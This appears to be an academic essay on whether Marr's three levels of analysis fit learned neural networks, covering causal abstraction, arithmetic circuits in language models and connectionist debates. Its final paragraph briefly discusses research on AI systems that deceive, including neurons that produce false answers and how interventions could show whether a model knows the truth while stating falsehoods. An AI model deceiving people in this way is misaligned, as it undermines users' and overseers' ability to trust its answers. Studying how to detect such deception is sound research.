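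These models can also reuse an arithmetic feature in different contexts. The feature in Claude for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations. In one citation, it helped Claude predict the year of a journal's 36th volume by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing it with the feature for adding two 9s changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. A memorized list of sums would not by itself explain this reuse.

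So the argument does not establish that an ensemble has no algorithm. We can even write the ensemble as a causal model, in which each possible answer c gets

score(c) = w₁(c) × R₁(a, b) + w₂(c) × R₂(a, b) + … + w₃₂₀₀(c) × R₃₂₀₀(a, b)

Here R₁ is how strongly the first rule responds to the numbers a and b, and w₁(c) is how much it favors the answer c. The ensemble outputs the answer with the highest score. We can intervene by switching off a rule or by giving it the value it has on another problem. The ensemble meets all of causal abstraction's requirements for a procedure.

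The remaining objection is that the causal model explains too little. With one rule for each neuron, it is little more than the network's own wiring with labels attached. It can predict the effect of switching off a neuron, and the 29-point drop shows that the labels have some value. But it doesn't explain why the rules add up to the right answer so often, or predict whether they will on untested kinds of problems.

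### Four verdicts

One possible conclusion is that such a model has no algorithmic level. This would be right for a task if every faithful description of the model were about as long as the list of neurons. To support it, researchers would have to search for intermediate quantities, such as the partial products in a multiplication, using methods that had found similar quantities elsewhere, and find none. Even then the evidence would be weak, because a search can fail for many reasons. The conclusion already looks wrong for addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which computes a sum that the researchers could transfer from one task to another. It is more plausible for multiplication, for which nobody in these studies found such a quantity.

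The algorithm could also be flat and parallel, so that all the rules contribute to the answer at once and none depends on another. Researchers could test this by switching off two rules together, which should change each answer's score by the sum of the changes from switching off each one alone. Any rule that feeds into a later one would tend to break this pattern. Some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found seem to feed into later ones, and Llama computes 14 as an intermediate step before reaching February, so a flat description probably fits only the last stage of the computation.

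The model might also use different algorithms for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues make this precise with combined causal models, which divide the inputs into groups and give each group its own intermediate variables. In one of their illustrations, a network adds three numbers from 1 to 10 in a way that depends on the first:

| First number x | Intermediate value | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | P = x + y | P + z |
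| 4 to 6 | P = y + z | x + P |
| 7 to 10 | P = x + y + z | P |

The last row doesn't specify the steps, so this combination explains only the 60% of inputs in the first two rows. A single failed interchange rules out a perfect fit, so Pîslar and colleagues wanted a more flexible measure than the largest perfect set, which Geiger and colleagues had used for BERT.

Combined models are easy to overfit. Pîslar and colleagues grouped inputs according to which interventions had succeeded, and scored each group only on pairs within it. The scores therefore don't measure the effect of copying a value from a run on one group into a run on another. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers could state the boundary between groups in advance and then confirm it on new inputs. The operation sign is an obvious candidate for that boundary, because so many of the important neurons in Llama3-8B are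 specific to one operation. Dividing inputs into groups fits less well within a single operation, since each problem seems to involve many rules at once.

The remaining view is that having an algorithmic level is a matter of degree, so a network follows a short algorithm to the extent that the algorithm predicts the effects of interventions on a large share of inputs. That share can depend a lot on the accuracy required, as in the Boolean logic task that Pîslar and colleagues used. When they required an IIA of 100%, even their best combination of causal models left out 12% of the inputs, but when they accepted 80%, each causal model covered all the inputs on its own. However, the task had only two possible answers, so even a poor match could have scored fairly well.

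Evidence for this verdict would include a short algorithm that fits better and better as training goes on, and errors that become more common where the algorithm's margin is small. Wen and colleagues found such errors in Qwen3-4B, and the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B do most, but not all, of the addition in their layer. It would count against the verdict if an algorithm fit some inputs perfectly and the rest not at all. For addition, the existence of an algorithmic level seems to me a matter of degree, though this is also the least demanding of the four verdicts. To compare two models by degree, researchers would have to decide how much accuracy or coverage to give up for a shorter description, and they have no agreed way to do that.

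## Objections that the three levels misfit learned, distributed computation

The designers of Marr's cash register knew what it should compute before they chose its method and parts. Nobody chooses a trained network's method, and the network stores what it has learned in connections that contribute to many different answers. Some critics conclude that three is the wrong number of levels for such a system. Others object that the levels aren't independent, or that distinguishing them doesn't help research. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others. For example, even if there were exactly three levels, it might be impossible to study them separately.

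### Broadbent and the distributed model of memory

McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, described a model of memory in which many simple units excite and inhibit one another through adjustable connections. John Morton's logogen model, an older rival, instead gives each word its own detector. The psychologist Donald Broadbent commented on McClelland and Rumelhart's model in *A question of levels* (1985). Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, report that he accepted that memory was probably distributed but considered this a matter of implementation. They say he placed psychology at the computational level and therefore thought psychological evidence was irrelevant to the case for the model.

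Rumelhart and McClelland replied that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, where both local and distributed models belong. The computational level doesn't cover how long a computation takes or how a system represents information, but psychologists study both when they ask which problems take people longest or how noise affects performance. Broadbent also argued that local and distributed storage can support the same computations. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that different sorting methods also produce the same result, although one may take far longer than another on a long list.

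People recognize a word more easily if they have met it recently, but the benefit depends on whether the word comes back in the same form. A logogen theorist might explain this by giving a word separate logogens for print and speech. A distributed model doesn't need them. Suppose the printed word *cat* activates three units in the pattern (1, 1, 0) and the spoken word activates them in the pattern (1, 0, 1). After someone reads the word, learning adds a tenth of the printed pattern to the weights that lead to the next unit. That unit's response to the printed word rises by 0.2 and its response to the spoken word by 0.1, so the spoken word gets half the benefit. Rumelhart and McClelland point out that nobody then has to decide how many logogens a word has.

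Causal abstraction agrees with them that the two models differ in more than implementation, since it can distinguish systems that compute the same function. But its description of this network would leave out the overlap between the two patterns, which explains why reading the word makes it easier to recognize in speech. Because the patterns are not identical, a reversible linear map can give each its own variable that we can set without changing the other. The translated model then has two separate variables, much like two logogens.

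### Whether the levels are independent

Connectionists, who model the mind with networks, have trouble accepting Marr and Poggio's claim that their four levels are "nearly independent". Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon, who said that if you believe the connection is the computation, Marr's separation of algorithm from implementation is absolutely wrong. Pillow adds that Marr wrote before the rise of deep learning, in which the architecture and the learning rule often determine what a network can compute.

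The physical system limits the choice of algorithm, as Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) show with a calculation in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation*. People can recognize an object or answer an easy true-or-false question in about half a second. Neurons take about 5 milliseconds per step, which leaves time for only about 100 steps in a row. A conventional program could not come close to finishing such a task in 100 steps, so the brain must do a great deal in parallel.

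Bechtel and Shagrir accept such limits. They argue that evidence at each level can constrain the others, since some algorithms won't run on the available components, and knowing the algorithm can guide the search for those components. But these limits don't make the explanations at two levels the same. For example, a hundred-step limit rules out many algorithms for recognizing a face but doesn't identify the one the brain uses.

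NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, suggests that the levels can be separated even in a learned system. It had 309 units and 18,629 weights, and training from new random weights produced a different network each time. Churchland and Sejnowski describe how researchers averaged the activity of its 80 hidden units for each of 79 letter-sound pairings. In all the networks they analyzed, the patterns for vowels clustered together, apart from those for consonants. We can describe this organization without referring to the weights, and the same description fits all of those networks.

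The clusters don't show that NETtalk uses the distinction between vowels and consonants. An interchange intervention could test this by taking only the part of the activity that separates the two groups, copying it from one word to another, and checking whether the sound changes as predicted. If the same causal model passed this test in every network, we would have one algorithm with several implementations, as in Marr's examples. But researchers would still have found it by looking inside the networks. Causal abstraction can therefore support the claim that an algorithm doesn't depend on one set of weights, but not the stronger claim that we could discover it while ignoring the weights.

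Boone and Piccinini (2015) reject that stronger claim in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*. They argue that traditional cognitive science treated its explanations as distinct and autonomous from mechanistic ones, whereas cognitive neuroscience combines representation, computation and mechanism across many levels of organization. Causal abstraction is closer to their view than to the traditional one, because it tests an algorithm by intervening inside the network.

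### Symbolic rules as approximations

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) placed connectionist models at a "subconceptual" level, between the conceptual and neural levels. At the conceptual level, a theorist describes thinking with symbols for whole concepts and rules for manipulating them. In a connectionist network, such a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units, and a single unit stands for something finer. These units also differ from real neurons. They have no location and exchange only one kind of continuous signal, while real neurons have positions in space and use several kinds of signals, some of them discrete.

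Some critics compared the conceptual and subconceptual levels to two programming languages. They likened a symbolic theory to a program in Pascal, which is designed for people to read, and the network to the assembly code that a compiler makes from it. They concluded that we might as well study the symbolic theory. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two versions match exactly only because the compiler made one from the other. If someone writes directly in assembly code, there may be no equivalent Pascal program. Similarly, a trained network may have no exact symbolic equivalent, because gradient descent adjusts weights without starting from a program in a higher-level language.

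They preferred an analogy from physics that Smolensky had suggested. Newtonian mechanics gives nearly the same predictions as quantum theory over a wide range of situations, and physicists know when it will fail. Similarly, Smolensky expected a symbolic description to be quite precise when someone consciously follows a memorized rule, but only rough for intuitive processes such as speaking one's native language. He thought an important job for the theory was to work out where the symbolic approximation holds and why.

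Causal abstraction makes the difference between the two analogies precise. A compiled program corresponds to an exact transformation, and Newtonian mechanics to an approximate one. The hand-built network for the hierarchical equality task is like Newtonian mechanics on a small scale, because researchers can work out from its weights exactly when the XNOR circuit stops predicting its answers. They rarely know this much about a trained network. If its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 90%, they know the size of the error but may not know what causes it.

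*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* argues that symbols belong at the computational level and that networks provide the better account of the algorithmic level. Networks now show abilities that people once took as evidence of symbols in the mind, so in the paper's view these abilities are weak evidence that people think with symbols. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that matched no sentence in its training data. But grammar and logic still belong in an account of what the networks had to learn, because the networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems.

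This proposal is easy to confuse with Smolensky's position, because on both views networks approximate symbolic rules. Smolensky's symbolic models roughly describe the process, while the more recent proposal uses symbols to describe the problem. The same formal system can do either. Logic, for example, can specify which conclusions follow from which premises, or it can specify the steps a reasoner takes. Interventions are relevant to the claim about steps. If a network reasons well but has no internal variable that behaves like the premises of an inference, that is evidence against logic as its algorithm, but logic can still be the standard for its answers.

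The proposal is compatible with some networks implementing symbolic systems. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* calls for a better theoretical understanding of when one type of system implements another. Abstraction-under-translation might provide this, but given Sutter and colleagues' theorem, it can't settle the debate about symbols unless researchers restrict the translations.

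### The number of levels

Churchland and Sejnowski hold that only research can determine how many levels of organization it takes to understand a nervous system. They list molecules, membranes, cells, circuits, networks, maps and brain systems, followed by several levels of behavior, and think researchers may add more.

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that we understand the logic gates in the chips, the matrix multiplications in the transformer and the training objective that engineers chose. These seem to fill all three of Marr's levels, but we still don't know the procedure by which a language model reaches its decisions, which the algorithmic level was meant to describe.

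We can answer both objections by asking Marr's three questions about the parts of a system as well as the whole, such as the part of the cash register that handles the carried digit. The blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* applies this idea to computers. A processor contains arithmetic units, which consist of logic circuits, which consist of logic gates, and we can ask the three questions at each stage. The post argues that Marr recognized only a cognitive level and a neural level of mechanism when there are many levels, but its own example still uses his three questions.

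*Marr's Three Levels* discusses a Lisp program in which taking the first item from a list is a single step. The program doesn't specify how the machine stores the list or finds the item. Finding the item is itself a task that different algorithms could perform, so a basic step in one explanation can be the function to be explained in the next.

For language models, the missing procedure is the one a particular trained model uses, for example to add two numbers, whereas matrix multiplication is part of the software that runs any transformer. We can ask Marr's three questions about the model, and again about the software and the chip. This reply allows for as many levels of organization as Churchland and Sejnowski might propose, but it doesn't answer a critic who thinks Marr left out a question.

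Smolensky suggested that to predict high-level behavior, we can ignore everything below the highest level that we can describe exactly. In an artificial network, that level is usually its arithmetic, because the formulas determine every activation apart from rounding, so a researcher can predict an answer without considering transistors. This is a good practical reason to treat weights and activations as the network's implementation, even though Marr would have reserved that term for the chip. Nobody has such an exact description of a brain above the level of neurons.

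Maley (2021) argues in *The physicality of representation* that the algorithmic and implementational levels are the same in analog computation. In a mercury thermometer, for instance, the column rises with temperature, so its height is both the representation and the physical quantity. Maley concludes that if brains compute this way, Marr's framework needs only two levels.

An ordinary digital chip, by contrast, stores an activation as a string of bits, and it doesn't use half the voltage for 0.5 that it uses for 1. Engineers could build an analog chip that did, and Maley's argument might then apply to how that chip represents activations. But the network could have the same activations as before, and whether they implemented the XNOR circuit would still be an open question. The collapse would remove only the bottom step in the chain of descriptions.

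### Learning as the missing level

Marr's questions are about what a system does now, not how it came to do it. In his 2012 revision of the framework, Poggio proposed making learning its own level, above the computational level, and was sure that Marr would have agreed. He also added evolution and several kinds of physical description, bringing the total to seven levels by Pillow's count.

In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording pointed out that fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They therefore proposed that we understand such a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule. They conjectured that brains, too, may be easier to understand through the rules by which they develop and learn than through the resulting properties.

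Children's mistakes with verbs show what an account of learning can explain. Many children say *went* correctly, later start saying *goed*, and eventually return to *went*. Smolensky discusses a model of this by Rumelhart and McClelland, in which all verbs share the same connections. A much simpler network shows the idea. Suppose each verb activates one unit that all verbs share and one unit of its own, and the network adds *-ed* when the sum of their two weights is positive:

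| Stage of learning | Shared weight | Weight for *go* | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few verbs, mostly irregular | −1 | 0 | −1 | *went* |
| Many new regular verbs | 2 | 0 | 2 | *goed* |
| More practice with *go* | 2 | −3 | −1 | *went* |

The child loses a form she used to get right because new regular verbs raise the shared weight before *go* has developed a weight strong enough to cancel it. A description of any single stage can't explain this loss. Critics disputed how well the original model matched children's speech, but this kind of explanation answers a question that Marr's three levels leave out.

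The same example shows why learning can't replace the algorithmic level. The architecture, the objective and the learning rule are the same in all three rows. The first and last rows also give the same output, but an intervention reveals a difference between them. If we switch off the unit for *go*, the early network still produces *went*, while the late one produces *goed*.

Lillicrap and Kording could reply that the training data differ between the rows. If we add the data, the starting weights and the number of training steps to their list, it determines the final network completely. But to find out what that network does, we would generally have to run the training, which would give us the weights, and we would still have to explain them. Keller and Eisenmann note that many capabilities of language models have surprised researchers who already knew the objective, the training data and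 the architecture. The proposal is most attractive for a network that has no description much shorter than its weights, as might be true of some heuristic ensembles. The recipe might then be the only compact explanation available.

Causal abstraction doesn't supply the missing level. Researchers can use it to compare training checkpoints and find when a variable first appears, but it doesn't explain why training produced that variable. Adding the training data to the causal model as a cause of the weights would give a causal explanation of learning, but relating that explanation to the network's final algorithm would still require a separate theory.

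### Choosing an algorithm by its cost

Marr asked why a function suits its task. Researchers who use resource-rational analysis ask a similar question about algorithms. Ku and colleagues describe the approach as applying the principle of optimization at the algorithmic level to find the cognitive processes a rational agent might use. Its main proponents in cognitive science include Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who assume that computation uses limited resources and that a good algorithm balances the quality of its results against the resources it uses.

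Consider three ways for a cash register to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Counting up needs no stored sums but takes 49.5 steps on average. The school method needs a table of 100 sums of single digits and takes three lookups, one for each column and one for the carry. A full table takes only one lookup but must hold 10,000 sums. If every stored sum and every step costs one unit, then

total cost = stored sums + steps per addition × number of additions

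| Additions in the register's lifetime | Counting up | School method | Full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 106 | 10,002 |
| 1,000 | 49,500 | 3,100 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 495,000 | 30,100 | 20,000 |

All three methods compute the same function, but each is the most efficient for one of these registers. So we can sometimes explain why a system uses a particular algorithm with the same form of argument that Marr uses to explain why it computes a particular function.

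This by itself doesn't merge the levels, since we can still separate the sums from the steps that produce them. The boundary becomes less clear when the time those steps take changes the answers. A hurried shopper may round 37 and 48 to 40 and 50 and get 90 instead of 85. If time is short enough, rounding is the best thing to do, and we can't say what function the shopper should compute until we know how long each step takes. Pillow cites proponents of resource-rational analysis who argue on these grounds against keeping the levels apart, since approximations and limits on algorithms don't arise in an analysis at the computational level.

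When a hurried shopper rounds prices before adding them, a defender of Marr can keep exact addition at the computational level and treat the rounding as part of the algorithm. This keeps a standard for measuring the shopper's error, such as the gap between an estimate of 90 and the exact total of 85. But it gives up the idea that the computational level specifies the function a system actually computes, and in this example the levels are no longer independent, though they are still distinct.

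Causal abstraction can test whether a system follows the algorithm that such an analysis predicts, but the analysis also needs a penalty for computation, which causal abstraction doesn't supply. For an ordinary transformer, it is often unclear what this penalty would be, because the usual loss doesn't penalize unnecessary steps. The penalty matters more when a model can reason in writing before it answers. Ku and colleagues mention research on how many tokens a language model should generate, where the model should stop once the expected improvement in its answer no longer justifies the extra computation.

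### Starting from the task

Marr recommended analyzing the task before looking for the algorithm or the mechanism. Pillow objects that this has worked only for fairly easy problems. One success is explaining how animals locate sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear first, so the brain can find its direction by measuring the delay. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along lines of different lengths to a row of detectors, each of which responds when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 0.3 milliseconds before the right, it activates the detector whose left line is 0.3 milliseconds slower than its right. Biologists found evidence for such delay lines in owls' brains only decades later.

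Recognizing objects has proved much harder to analyze in advance. Pillow argues that Marr's approach to vision, which began with edges and blobs and built up a sketch of visible surfaces, was a dead end for computer vision. Networks trained on large sets of images overtook it. Neuroscientists have also made many discoveries that no theory of the task had predicted, such as grid cells, which help represent an animal's location.

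Even an analysis that seems to ignore hardware may be influenced by it. In an article based on a 1986 talk, McClelland observed that psychology had taken many theories of language, problem solving and knowledge from attempts to program intelligent behavior on conventional computers. Those computers carry out instructions one at a time, which makes some algorithms seem more natural than others.

Bechtel and Shagrir defend the top-down approach with an example from proponents of probabilistic models. If a pocket calculator uses symbols we don't understand, we are more likely to work out its algorithm once we realize that it adds. But we first have to discover that it adds. Bechtel and Shagrir think that clues from the environment can help, but that Marr was too optimistic in assuming the relevant facts about the environment would always be apparent.

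We know a network's training objective, which is a clue to the task it performs. For a language model, however, "predict the next token" is too general for us to infer which smaller tasks the model has learned to solve. Even knowing the exact task doesn't always lead us to the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues knew that their network had learned to add mod 113, but they found that it does so by representing numbers as rotations around circles by studying its weights and activations. Mathematicians could have thought of this method in advance, but nothing in the definition of addition favors it over a table of sums.

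This counts against Marr's order of research but not against his distinction between the levels. Rumelhart and McClelland did not object to starting from the task, although they worked in a different order themselves. The causal abstraction test is also the same whether a researcher derived the candidate algorithm from the task or found it by studying activations. But the test needs a candidate, so it can't replace either way of finding one.

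A more radical objection is that Marr's "why" may have no answer for much of what a learned system does. Ku and colleagues report that some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind doubt that many aspects of human behavior have a functional explanation. GPT-4's preference for 30 over 29 when it counts letters is a similar case, so we shouldn't assume that everything a network computes suits some task.

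### Whether the distinction helps research

Even if the levels are coherent, they may not be useful. Pillow gives the example of recurrent networks, which take their own activations as input and which neuroscientists often use to model brain circuits. One could plausibly place research on them at any of Marr's levels, and in Pillow's experience, arguments about which level is right are unproductive. Pillow finds it more useful to distinguish models that describe patterns in data from models that show how best to achieve an objective. The disagreement over whether circuits in language models are algorithmic or implementational suggests that this complaint applies to artificial networks too.

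Pillow's article was one side of a debate that began at a symposium on Marr in 2019. Máté Lengyel argued the other side in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*. The introductory text *Blueprints of the Mind* describes Lengyel's position as pluralistic and as extending Marr's idea to contemporary computational neuroscience. Pillow objects mainly to treating the levels as the default framework, and doesn't want to abandon them entirely.

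The strongest case for the three levels is that they help researchers separate claims, which doesn't require assigning a whole method to one level. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which places circuits at the implementational level, gives an example from grammar. One study might show that a model completes sentences grammatically. Another might show that it first finds the subject, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb to match. A third might identify the neurons that encode whether the subject is plural. Evidence for the first claim isn't evidence for the second, and researchers could agree on this while disagreeing about which level circuits belong to.

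The levels can also lead researchers to methods they might otherwise overlook. Ku and colleagues use experiments from psychology to study models that take both images and text. These models easily find a target with a distinctive feature, such as a red shape among blue ones. When they must find a red circle among red squares and blue circles, they become less accurate as the number of other shapes increases. People have similar difficulty, likely because both people and models mix up the features of objects when they process many at once. The experiment gives evidence about a model's algorithm without requiring access to its activations, which the developer keeps private. This evidence is weaker than what an interchange intervention would provide, and psychologists could have run the experiment without referring to Marr's levels.

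Leaving out the computational level can make a result hard to interpret. He and his colleagues discuss deception by AI systems, which they say researchers have studied mainly at the level of implementation. Suppose a team finds neurons that make a model give false answers when active. The neurons might be part of a method for deceiving people, or they might simply make the model worse at recalling facts. To tell the difference, the team has to decide what counts as deception, a question about the function, and find out whether the model represents the true answer while giving the false one, a question about the algorithm. Interchange interventions can help answer the second question, but only after someone has defined deception.
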